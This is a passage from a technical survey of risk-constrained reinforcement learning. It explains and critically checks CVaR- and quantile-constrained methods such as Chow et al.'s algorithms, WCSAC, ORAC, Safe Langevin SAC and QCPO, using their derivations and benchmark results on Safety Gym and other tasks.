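The algorithm minimises over the policy's parameters $\theta$ and over $\nu$, and maximises over $\lambda \ge 0$. The three gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(G + \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}(C-\nu)^+\Big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

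$$\partial_\nu L = \lambda\Big(1 - \frac{\Pr(C \ge \nu)}{\varepsilon}\Big), \qquad \partial_\lambda L = \nu + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big] - d .$$

(Where the distribution has a jump at $\nu$, the second is one of several valid slopes.) The trajectory-based algorithm runs a batch of complete episodes, estimates these gradients by averages and makes three updates:

1. It raises $\nu$ if more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the episodes cost at least $\nu$, and lowers it if fewer do.
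2. It changes the policy to make episodes with a high operating cost less likely. Episodes with $C > \nu$ count extra, in proportion to the excess.
3. It raises $\lambda$ if the estimated CVaR is above $d$, and lowers it otherwise.

The version for the chance constraint needs no $\nu$. It replaces the excess by a fixed charge of $\lambda$ for each violation.

The updates run at different speeds, with $\nu$ fastest and $\lambda$ slowest. In round $k$ the step sizes could be $k^{-0.6}$ for $\nu$, $k^{-0.8}$ for $\theta$ and $k^{-1}$ for $\lambda$. Each sequence has an infinite sum, so the parameters can move any distance, but the squares have a finite sum, so the effect of sampling noise vanishes. The ratio of each step size to the next slower one also grows without limit. In the proof, we can therefore treat $\nu$ as already equal to the quantile when we analyse the policy, and the policy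 as already settled when we analyse $\lambda$.

Whole-episode gradients are noisy when episodes are long, so Chow and colleagues also developed actor-critic versions that learn at every step. These give the policy a remaining budget that starts at $\nu$ instead of $d$, and add a penalty of $\lambda/\varepsilon$ times any overrun at the end of the episode. This makes the task an ordinary Markov decision process, so a standard critic applies. The gradient for $\nu$ still depends on how the episode ends, so one version waits until then to update $\nu$. The other estimates the gradient from the difference between the critic's values at starting budgets slightly above and below $\nu$.

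An agent that always chooses the action with the best CVaR from that step on may not follow the policy with the best CVaR for the whole episode. Luo and colleagues point to examples of this by Lim and Malik.

### What Chow and colleagues proved

The trajectory-based algorithms converge with probability 1 to a *locally* optimal policy, which no small change of parameters would improve. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a bound on episode length, a smoothly parameterised policy, and at least one policy that stays strictly within the constraint. The actor-critic versions also require the critic's error to vanish, and those for CVaR must draw their samples from the discounted visit frequencies. An agent that runs its policy visits late states more often than those frequencies imply, and Chow and colleagues leave sampling from such runs to future work.

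The theorems don't establish how long convergence takes, how often the agent breaks the limit along the way, or how much worse a local optimum may be than the best policy. In the trajectory-based version, the policy also doesn't have access to its remaining budget, which can lose it most of the reward, as the previous section's opening example showed. Montenegro and colleagues prove convergence to a global optimum for expected costs, but they assume that a small gradient always means a nearly optimal policy, up to a fixed error. This assumption largely rules out poor local optima.

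### Buying goods and showing advertisements

In the first test, a buyer has up to 20 steps to make a purchase. At each step, the price doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves, and the buyer either accepts it or pays 0.1 to wait. The same discounted cost was used for both the objective and the constraint, with $d = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The table gives results over 10,000 simulated purchases.

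| Method | Average cost | 0.95-quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit, $\nu$ updated at every step | 1.326 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit, $\nu$ updated after each episode | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
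| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

Every constrained policy met its own limit. The last one had a quantile below 3 but a CVaR above 4, so keeping the quantile within a limit does not guarantee that the CVaR is within it.

The table also shows how poor a local optimum can be. Any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint, so the best chance-constrained policy should cost no more than 1.326 on average, but the actor-critic algorithm settled at 1.817. The unconstrained results look weak too. The paper describes 5 as a maximum price, although its formula takes the larger of 5 and the current price. If 5 is a cap, a buyer who accepts the opening price of 1 always pays 1, which is less than any average in the table.

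Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their CVaR policies stay well below the limit, and suggest mixing such a policy with the unconstrained one until the mixture exactly meets the limit. This works if a coin toss before each episode picks the policy, because CVaR changes continuously with the bias of the coin, although not in proportion to it. For example, a fair toss between a route that costs 0 and one that costs 50 has an average cost of 25 but a $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ of 50.

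The second test used a simulator of website visitors that Adobe had built from a large company's data. The agent chose among four classes of advertisement over 15 visits and earned 1 for each click, discounted by 0.98 per visit. The constraint required an average of at least 0.12 clicks among the worst-served 5% of users. Policy gradient reached 0.126 with the constraint and 0.037 without it, but the constraint lowered total clicks per user from 0.396 to 0.287.

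These numbers cannot describe the worst 5%. A user's total is either 0 or at least 0.75, the value of a single click on the last visit. If the worst 5% averaged 0.126, more than 95% of users must have clicked at least once, and the overall average would be at least 0.71. The reported figures fit an average over the worst 95%, so the paper probably mixes up $\alpha$ and its complement. In that case the experiment provides little evidence about protecting the worst-served users.

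### Few useful episodes and flat tails

Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sample episodes in the first test and 1,000,000 in the second. One reason CVaR requires so many is that only the worst share $\varepsilon$ of episodes affects the constraint's gradient. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a batch of 100 episodes, the direction of the update depends on about five of them.

Luo and colleagues discuss a further difficulty that arises when the tail is flat. Suppose 10% of episodes cost 50 and the rest cost nothing, with $d = 25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Then $\nu$ settles at 50 and the excess $C - \nu$ is zero even in the worst episodes. The constraint therefore contributes nothing to the policy's gradient, however many samples are used, although CVaR is twice the limit. If the share of costly episodes fell from 10% to 6%, a chance constraint would reflect the improvement, but CVaR would still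 be 50.

An earlier remedy, which Luo and colleagues credit to Greenberg and others, starts training with $\varepsilon$ close to 1 and lowers it gradually. Luo and colleagues themselves build the policy from two parts,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + \big(1 - w(s)\big)\,\pi_{\text{n}}(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_{\text{n}}$ ignores risk and can learn from every stored episode. Only the weight $w$ and the adjustable part $\pi'$ depend on the scarce tail data. In a maze where the shortest path crosses a square with a wildly varying reward, the cautious route differs from the shortest one mainly near the start, so $w$ was high there and low elsewhere.

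The mixture learned cautious policies in some simulated robot tasks where the plain CVaR gradient failed. It suits tasks where caution matters only in some states. Luo and colleagues do not prove that it converges, and they maximise the CVaR of the return instead of keeping a cost within a limit.

### Trust-region CVaR

Kim and Oh work around the scarcity of tail samples by assuming that the discounted episode cost follows a normal distribution. As in WCSAC, CVaR then depends only on the mean and variance, which every episode helps to estimate. One critic learns the expected cost and another learns the expected squared cost.

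Their main theorem bounds the CVaR of a new policy using data from the old one. The bound is an estimate from those data plus a penalty that grows with the largest change in action probabilities in any state. Because the penalty would force very small updates, the algorithm leaves it out and instead keeps the new policy within a trust region, as CPO does. The theorem therefore does not cover the algorithm's updates, and its bound applies to the true CVaR only if costs are normally distributed.

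In experiments with $\varepsilon = 0.125$ and a limit of 0.025 per step, TRC met the limit on Safety Gym's Goal task with all three robots. With the Point robot, its CVaR was 0.017, compared with 0.058 for CPO and 0.167 for WCSAC. However, Kim and Oh also calculated these CVaRs with the formula for a normal distribution, so the results do not test the method's normality assumption.

They also ran three of the policies on a real wheeled robot, ten times each. TRC had no collisions and earned a reward of 12.5, CPO collided four times and earned 3.2, and WCSAC had no collisions but earned −0.6. Ten runs are too few to rule out a collision rate of 10%, since a robot with that rate has a 35% chance of completing all ten without a collision.

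### CVaR-constrained PPO

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, add a CVaR constraint to PPO that applies to the return instead of a separate cost. Their method, CPPO, requires the average return of the worst episodes to stay above a level $\beta$. The aim is to make the agent robust to small errors in its sensors and small changes in its environment. They prove that the reward an agent can lose to such disturbances depends on the gap in value between its best and worst states, and they use CVaR as a practical way to raise the value of the worst states.

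The level $\beta$ moves during training, following the average of the worst episodes in the previous round. CPPO therefore pushes the agent to keep improving its bad episodes, but it never enforces a limit that a designer has set. The only guarantee about the constrained policy is that its expected return is at least

$$\frac{J^* - (1-\varepsilon)M}{\varepsilon},$$

where $J^*$ is the best unconstrained return and $M$ an upper bound on the return of any episode. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ this is negative unless $J^*$ exceeds 95% of $M$, so it is rarely informative.

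CPPO earned more reward than plain PPO on all five simulated locomotion tasks over ten seeds (182.5 against 122.0 on Swimmer, for example), although the spreads overlapped on most tasks. It did badly when Kim and Oh applied it to a cost limit in Safety Gym. With the Point robot, its CVaR was 0.124 against a limit of 0.025. They attribute this to noise in estimating CVaR from samples.

### Optimized certainty equivalents

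The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula has the form $\min_t \{t + \mathbb{E}[g(C - t)]\}$ with $g(x) = (x)^+/\varepsilon$. Other choices of $g$ give other risk measures, and the family is called *optimized certainty equivalents*. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) lists the entropic risk measure, which weights costs exponentially, and mean-variance models as members. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) notes that all members of the family are convex risk measures and that none rates a random reward above its mean.

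*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses this family of risk measures for constraints, but applies it to single steps. Its CVaR is the average cost of the worst share of steps, weighted by discounted visit frequency. A robot that spends 25 of 1,000 steps in hazards in every episode has the same per-step CVaR as one that spends 500 there in one episode out of twenty and none in the rest, if the hazard steps are spread evenly over time. But at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the CVaR of their undiscounted episode costs is 25 for the first robot and 500 for the second. If each step costs 0 or 1, a per-step CVaR limit below 1 is equivalent to an expected-cost constraint with a smaller budget. The per-step version is useful for quantities such as speed, where a few very fast steps are worse than many slightly fast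 ones.

In exchange, Lee and colleagues get stronger theoretical results. For a fixed $t$, their problem is an ordinary expected-cost problem, so the Lagrangian method gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem if some policy stays strictly below the constraint's limit. They extend this result to the problem of also choosing $t$, provided such a policy exists for every $t$ in some region around the best one. They criticise Chow and colleagues for not establishing any such link between the two problems. The criticism is fair for the optimal value, but Chow and colleagues do show that a local saddle point of their Lagrangian gives a locally optimal policy.

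In practice nobody knows that region, so the algorithm searches over all values of $t$. Lee and colleagues prove that it approaches a near-stationary point, where small changes in $t$ bring little improvement, to within an error that depends on how well PPO solves each inner problem. Their bound on the number of iterations grows with the eighth power of the required precision, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 256.

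They tested the method on Safety-Gymnasium, a newer version of Safety Gym, with noise added to the robot's actions. On four navigation tasks with the Point robot, the trained policies incurred no cost in their last ten episodes. Their reward was lower than unconstrained PPO's on Button (2.58 versus 24.29) and Goal (13.56 versus 21.89), but higher on Push (2.42 versus 0.93).

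## WCSAC: learning the cost distribution and constraining its tail

Estimating CVaR from whole episodes wastes data, because only the worst few episodes in each batch count. Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC; Yang and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates CVaR from the mean and variance of future cost, both of which it can learn from every stored step. It starts from soft actor-critic (SAC) with a Lagrange multiplier, adds a network that estimates the variance of the cost, and replaces the expected cost with the estimated CVaR. "Worst case" here means the average of the worst share $\varepsilon$ of outcomes, so WCSAC does not limit the single worst outcome.

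### Two networks for cost

Let $C$ be the discounted cost still to come when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. One network estimates the mean of $C$, written $Q_c(s,a)$, and another estimates its variance, $V_c(s,a)$. The first network is trained on the usual Bellman target. For the variance, Yang and colleagues use an equation from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019). The agent in that paper drove a simulated car and maximised the CVaR of its reward, with no separate cost.

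The equation follows from $C = c + \gamma C'$, where $C'$ is the cost from the next step onwards. Squaring both sides, averaging and subtracting the squared mean gives

$$V_c(s,a) = c^2 + 2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c'] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_c' + (Q_c')^2\big] - Q_c(s,a)^2 ,$$

where a prime marks the value at the next state and action. If the mean is exact, this simplifies to $\gamma^2(\mathbb{E}[V_c'] + \mathrm{Var}[Q_c'])$: the uncertainty that will remain after the next step, plus the uncertainty about where that step leads. Suppose there is no discounting, the current step is free, and the next state brings a certain cost of either 0 or 10 with equal probability. Nothing remains uncertain after that step, so the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5.

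The training loss is the squared error in the mean plus the squared error in the standard deviation. This loss introduces inaccuracy because each stored step contains only one next state. In the example, the sampled variance targets are $0 - 25 = -25$ and $100 - 25 = 75$. Their average is the correct variance, 25, but the loss compares square roots. If the program replaces negative targets with zero, the network learns a standard deviation of 4.3, the average of 0 and 8.7, instead of 5. In other cases, the network overestimates the standard deviation.

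### The Gaussian formula

WCSAC assumes that the future cost follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. CVaR then has a closed form,

$$\Gamma_\varepsilon(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon))}{\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{V_c(s,a)} ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. The factor in front of the standard deviation is 0 for $\varepsilon = 1$, 0.798 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 1.755 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2.063 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the formula is just the mean, and WCSAC becomes the ordinary Lagrangian version of SAC.

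For example, an undiscounted budget of 15 over 1,000 steps becomes a limit of 1.5 at a discount of 0.99. If the cost has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.25, the estimated CVaR for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is $0.8 + 1.755 \cdot 0.5 = 1.68$, which is too high even though the mean is only about half the limit. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the estimate is 1.20, so the action is acceptable.

(Tang and colleagues print the factor as $\varphi(\varepsilon)/\Phi(\varepsilon)$, which would be 0.735 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and barely larger for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The version in WCSAC is the correct one.)

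### The training loop

The agent acts, stores each step in a replay buffer, and repeatedly draws a batch of stored steps for the following updates:

1. It updates two reward critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, $Q_r$, to avoid overestimating reward. It also updates the two cost networks.
2. It changes the policy so as to reduce the average of $\beta \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q_r(s,a) + \lambda\,\Gamma_\varepsilon(s,a)$. The first term favours randomness, the second reward, and the third a low tail cost.
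3. It raises the entropy weight $\beta$ if the policy is less random than a set minimum, and lowers it otherwise.
4. It raises the multiplier $\lambda$ if the average of $\Gamma_\varepsilon$ over the batch exceeds $d$, and lowers it otherwise.
5. It moves slowly changing copies of the critics, which supply the Bellman targets, a little towards the current ones.

Yang and colleagues recommend setting a low minimum for the policy's randomness, or no minimum, because a robot that acts at random near a hazard will sometimes drive into it.

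### What exactly is limited

In the 2021 paper, a policy is safe if $\Gamma_\varepsilon(s_t,a_t) \le d$ at every step $t$. This condition differs from a CVaR limit on the cost of an episode because it ignores the cost already incurred, so the full budget is available again at every step. It can also be far stricter than an episode limit. With a discounted budget of 1.5, a robot that is certain to spend its next two steps in a hazard breaks the condition because its cost is 1.99, although the undiscounted budget allows 15 such steps per episode.

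The condition is strict, but it does not guarantee that the CVaR of the discounted episode cost stays within $d$. Suppose half of all episodes start in a state from which the cost is always 10, and the other half start in a state from which it is 100 with probability 0.005 and otherwise 0. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the CVaR is 10 from either state. Over all episodes it is 14.5, because the worst 5% include every episode that costs 100, and the rest of that 5% cost 10. The condition does guarantee the chance constraint, because if at most a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes exceeds $d$ from each starting point, then at most a share $\varepsilon$ does so overall.

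Training enforces a weaker constraint than the one in the definition, because the multiplier $\lambda$ is updated using only the average of $\Gamma_\varepsilon$ over stored steps. If $\Gamma_\varepsilon$ is 0.5 at 90% of those steps and 10 at the rest, the average is 1.45 and $\lambda$ falls, even though the robot is in serious danger at one step in ten. Some of the stored steps also come from older policies.

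Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, concede that the constraint should apply to starting states. They argue that every visited state can count as a starting state when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, and that using visited states works well in practice even when neither condition holds. This may justify using visited states, but it does not justify averaging their CVaRs. In the earlier example of a fair coin toss between a route that costs 0 and one that costs 50, the average of the routes' CVaRs is 25, while the CVaR of the toss is 50.

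### One hazard, three seeds

The 2021 experiments used two navigation tasks built with Safety Gym. In StaticEnv, the Point robot starts at a random position and must get past one fixed hazard to reach a fixed goal, and it loses 0.2 reward at each step. In DynamicEnv, the goal and several hazards change position every episode. The undiscounted budget was 15, and each method trained for 3 million steps with each of three random seeds. The table gives results for StaticEnv over 300 test runs, 100 per seed.

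| Method | Mean cost | Worst half | Worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, $\varepsilon = 0.9$ | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its mean cost within the limit, but almost all of that cost came from the worst tenth of runs, which averaged more than nine times the limit. The average cost of the worst tenth was far lower for SAC with no constraint. Only WCSAC with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ kept this average within the limit, narrowly, at 14.3. It also earned the lowest return in the table.

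With the two larger values of $\varepsilon$, WCSAC was much more cautious than its constraint required. Its CVaR was 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.9$ and 3.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$, against a limit of 15. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$, WCSAC adds only 0.195 standard deviations to the mean, so it should behave much like SAC-Lagrangian, but it had less than a third of SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost and twice its return. Each method had only three training runs, so luck may account for much of this. The 30 worst runs could even all come from one bad policy out of the three.

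The experiment also lacks a simple baseline, SAC-Lagrangian with a budget of 1.5. For WCSAC with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the CVaR is ten times the mean, up to rounding, because at least 90% of runs have almost no cost. For such a policy, a CVaR limit of 15 is equivalent to a mean limit of 1.5, so this baseline might have done as well without a variance network. For DynamicEnv, the harder task, Yang and colleagues report only average costs during training.

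### The Gaussian objection, and learned quantiles

Jung and colleagues object to the normal distribution because its density always falls off as the exponential of minus the squared distance from the mean. The mean and variance therefore determine the whole tail, and the estimate may be poor when $\varepsilon$ is small. Their method instead fits the tail with a Weibull distribution and learns its rate of decay.

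The earlier example of an episode that costs 0, 20 or 100, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, shows how large the error can be. Its mean is 3.6 and its standard deviation is 14.8. The Gaussian formula gives a $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ of 34, but the true value is 52. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the formula is conservative, giving 15.4 when the true value is 7.2.

In their 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian can underestimate the tail, so they replace the Gaussian with an implicit quantile network. This network takes a state, an action and a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and returns the cost that a share $\tau$ of outcomes stays below. Its loss weights underestimates by $\tau$ and overestimates by $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.9$, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an equally large overestimate, and the 0.9-quantile minimizes the expected loss. The team smooths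 the loss for small errors, which makes training easier but may bias the result. To estimate CVaR, the algorithm draws several levels at random between $1-\varepsilon$ and 1 and averages the network's outputs. The rest of WCSAC stays the same.

A toy problem about spies shows how the two critics differ. On each mission a spy chooses how much risk to take, and riskier missions bring more information but leave more traces, which are the cost. In one version every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is the sum of many independent amounts and is close to normally distributed. Both critics kept the CVaR within the limit in this version, but the Gaussian critic was more overcautious for small $\varepsilon$. In the other version, spies who have learned too little after five missions must retire, which splits the total costs into two clusters. Here the Gaussian critic met the limit only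 for $\varepsilon$ of about 0.7 or more. The quantile critic met it at every setting tested, though it also became overcautious as $\varepsilon$ fell.

The team also ran both critics on Safety Gym, with ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes per method. The budget was 25 on the two harder tasks, the level-1 versions of PointGoal and CarButton.

| Method | PointGoal: reward | Mean cost | Worst half | CarButton: reward | Mean cost | Worst half |
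|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 28.85 | 62.77 | 71.59 | 21.36 | 201.06 | 247.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.81 | 24.47 | 30.11 | 0.45 | 26.18 | 35.09 |
| Gaussian, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 23.08 | 40.39 | 61.19 | 11.45 | 65.03 | 80.86 |
| Quantiles, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 | 1.40 | 24.02 | 32.34 |
| Gaussian, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 | 7.06 | 58.51 | 62.97 |
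| Quantiles, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 | 0.64 | 15.95 | 20.13 |

Only the quantile critic with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ kept the worst half within the budget on both tasks. On CarButton, it did so by almost entirely giving up the task, earning 3% of unconstrained SAC's reward.

These results are weak evidence against the Gaussian assumption in particular. For $\varepsilon = 1$ the formula uses only the mean, so the shape of the tail doesn't matter, yet the Gaussian version overshot its limit just as badly. Switching to quantiles lowered the mean cost on PointGoal by 17.0 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and by 16.4 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The quantile network seems simply to have been the better critic. Yang and colleagues observed that the Gaussian version's multiplier soon settled at a small value, as it would if the policy were already safe, which suggests that its critic underestimated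 the cost.

For the Gaussian critic with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ on PointGoal, costs also varied surprisingly little, given that the layout changes in every episode. The worst half of episodes had an average cost of 38.3, so the better half averaged 36.2. Costs varied much more in later tests of WCSAC on the same kind of task. The paper's experiments on the two harder tasks also included no value of $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. According to the paper, the method has no proof of convergence and cannot keep the agent safe during training.

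### ORAC: exploring despite the risk

A cautious agent may never discover the safe way to do its task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a maze that has two paths to the goal. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present. The long path always costs 4. The cost limit is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. If the guard is present in 15% of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which an expected-cost constraint allows, but its CVaR is 20, which exceeds the limit, so the agent should take the long path.

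SAC-Lagrangian never settled on the long path. WCSAC did in six of ten training runs when the guard was present 15% of the time, and in three of ten when the guard was present 10% of the time. In the other WCSAC runs, the agents got stuck and took neither path, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to overestimating the long path's cost.

Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC) adds a second policy that only collects experience. It trains several critics from different starting weights and uses their disagreement as a measure of what the agent does not yet know. In each state, it computes an optimistic reward by adding a multiple of the critics' spread to their mean. It also computes an optimistic CVaR from cost quantiles that it lowers by a multiple of their spread. It then shifts the policy's intended action a limited distance in the direction that increases the optimistic reward minus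 $\lambda$ times the optimistic CVaR. For this step, it raises $\lambda$ where the optimistic CVaR is above the limit and reduces it where the CVaR is below. The final policy learns from the collected data exactly as in WCSAC.

In the maze, ORAC found the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one. The designers had helped all the agents by placing a small bonus along that path after early versions failed to explore it enough.

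The gains on larger tasks were smaller. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with episodes of 400 steps, a limit of 10 and ten seeds, the rewards of ORAC and WCSAC differed by less than the spread between seeds. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ on PointButton1, ORAC's CVaR was 9.6 and WCSAC's was 11.9, so only ORAC met the limit. For $\varepsilon = 0.25$, both exceeded it, ORAC with 12.7 and WCSAC with 11.4. ORAC's success at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ also depended on its two degrees of optimism. McCarthy and colleagues tried four other values for them, and the CVaR exceeded 10 each time.

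CityLearn is one of the few larger tests with a small tail share. It simulates a building that has to stay at a comfortable temperature through occasional power cuts. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a limit of 720, WCSAC had a CVaR of 699.7 and ORAC one of 702.8. SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains the mean cost, exceeded the limit with both its mean of 772.6 and its CVaR of 861.2. The reward, which penalises demand on the grid, was much lower for the two methods that met the limit, at −1,418 for WCSAC and −1,299 for ORAC, compared with −606 for SAC-Lagrangian.

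In an appendix to the paper, McCarthy and colleagues tested the 2022 version of WCSAC, which uses learned quantiles, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a limit of 10. They measured a CVaR of 14.3 on PointGoal1 and 25.8 on PointButton1. When they instead computed CVaR from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with an outer search for the best $\nu$, they got 9.0 and 13.0, so they used that version of WCSAC in the larger tests described above. They suspect that the quantile form is harder to optimise because it isn't linear in the distribution. But the quantile version did better in the maze, where the version with the formula didn't find the solution under any conditions.

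### Safe Langevin SAC: a multiplier that follows observed costs

All the methods so far in this section use a critic to set the multiplier on cost. If the critic underestimates the tail, the multiplier stays too low, and nothing corrects the mistake. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, by Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), instead sets the multiplier from a list of the costs of recent episodes. It uses the usual multiplier update, but replaces the mean cost with the average of the worst share $\varepsilon$ of the listed costs. The list holds undiscounted costs of whole episodes, so the method also doesn't need to convert the budget or average over stored steps. The policy update still relies on a quantile critic to identify risky actions. The name comes from a separate change, which adds random noise (Langevin dynamics) to the training of three pairs of reward critics so that they do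 not all make the same errors.

Keswani and colleagues prove that if the root-mean-square error of the learned quantiles is $\delta$, the error in CVaR is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The worst case is when all the critic's errors lie in the tail. The bound is $1.4\delta$ for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $4.5\delta$ for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A designer could subtract this bound from the budget if $\delta$ were known, but in practice it isn't, and the experiments used the full budget. They argue that $\delta$ was small because the critic's training loss fell quickly. However, that loss compares the critic with targets computed partly from its own estimates, not with the true distribution.

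The tests covered ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and five seeds. Six were "velocity" tasks, in which a simulated body such as a humanoid or a four-legged ant has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. The new method had the lowest mean cost on seven of the ten tasks, counting one tie, and a higher return than WCSAC on nine. Some of the comparisons with WCSAC, which here used learned quantiles:

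| Task | WCSAC: return | Mean cost | Safe Langevin SAC: return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, velocity | 2,846 | 10.60 | 3,104 | 3.57 |
| Walker, velocity | 2,705 | 29.10 | 3,004 | 5.10 |
| Humanoid, velocity | 2,995 | 7.20 | 5,184 | 0.00 |
| CarGoal1 | 10.34 | 6.80 | 22.16 | 10.07 |
| PointGoal1 | 5.48 | 3.17 | 11.04 | 16.93 |

The results on the two Goal tasks do not fit the argument for the new multiplier, which is that an optimistic critic makes WCSAC too lax. WCSAC was too cautious on these tasks, with a mean cost of 3.17 against a budget of 25, and the new method doubled the return by using more of the budget. Setting the multiplier from the observed tail can correct too much caution as well as too little. But the two algorithms also differ in their reward critics, and none of the ablations switches the multiplier back to the critic's estimate, so it is unknown how much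 of the improvement comes from the multiplier.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) points out that the Safety-Gymnasium tables report only mean costs, although the method constrains a tail. The tail here is the worst half, and because costs are never negative, its average can be at most twice the overall mean. The mean was below 12.5 on seven of the ten tasks, so the worst half averaged less than 25 on those. On PointGoal1 it could have averaged as much as 34. The means constrain the worst tenth much less, since its average could be up to ten times the overall mean.

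Keswani and colleagues tested the methods in a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, where the limit was 0.1 collisions or departures from the road per episode. None of the trained agents met this limit, but Safe Langevin SAC came closest.

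## QCPO and its successor: constraining a quantile directly

A CVaR limit implies the chance constraint, but it forbids some policies that the chance constraint would allow. Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO), the method of Jung and colleagues, limits the $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile of the episode cost instead, which is equivalent to the chance constraint. It uses a Lagrange multiplier in the familiar way,

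$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(q_{1-\varepsilon}(\pi) - d\big),$$

so training needs the gradient of a quantile, and the usual formula does not supply it.

### Why the ordinary policy gradient fails

The policy gradient for expected cost relies on the Bellman equation, which holds because expected costs, unlike quantiles, can be averaged over actions and next states.

Suppose the agent chooses between two actions, A and B, with equal probability. The step has zero cost, there is no discounting, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

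| | Future cost | 0.8-quantile | Share of episodes above 9.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | uniform between 0 and 10 | 8 | 4% |
| Action B | uniform between 0 and 15 | 12 | 36% |
| Coin toss | a mixture of the two | 9.6 | 20% |

The average of 8 and 12 is 10, but the quantile of the mixture is 9.6. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, the quantile is $24/(2+p)$, which has a slope of −3.84 at $p = 0.5$. Raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.51 therefore lowers the quantile by about 0.038. We can check the algorithms against this slope.

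### A weighted Bellman relation

Let $q(s)$ be the $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile of the discounted future cost from state $s$, and let $p_s$ be the probability density of that cost. Jung and colleagues prove that a weighted version of the Bellman equation holds approximately:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\{c + \gamma q(s') - q(s)\}\big] \approx 0, \qquad w = \frac{p_{s'}\big((q(s)-c)/\gamma\big)}{\gamma\, p_s(q(s))} .$$

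The numerator of the weight $w$ is the density, given the next state, of the future cost that would bring the total to exactly $q(s)$. A step gets a high weight if the total cost is then likely to end right at the quantile. The weights average 1.

In the coin-toss example, the densities at 9.6 are 1/10 after A, 1/15 after B and 1/12 for the mixture, so the weights are 1.2 and 0.8. The weighted average is $0.5 \cdot 1.2 \cdot 8 + 0.5 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 12 = 9.6$, which is the correct quantile. The relation is exact here because both distribution functions are straight lines over the relevant range, but it is only approximate when they curve.

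### The extra cost and the fixed base policy

The next step turns the quantile into an expected sum, to which the policy gradient applies. Jung and colleagues add to each step an artificial cost

$$\tilde c(s,a) = (w - 1)\,\big(c + \gamma q(s')\big),$$

and show that $q(s_0)$ is approximately the expected discounted sum of $c + \tilde c$. In the example the extra cost is 1.6 for A and −2.4 for B, which brings both actions to 9.6.

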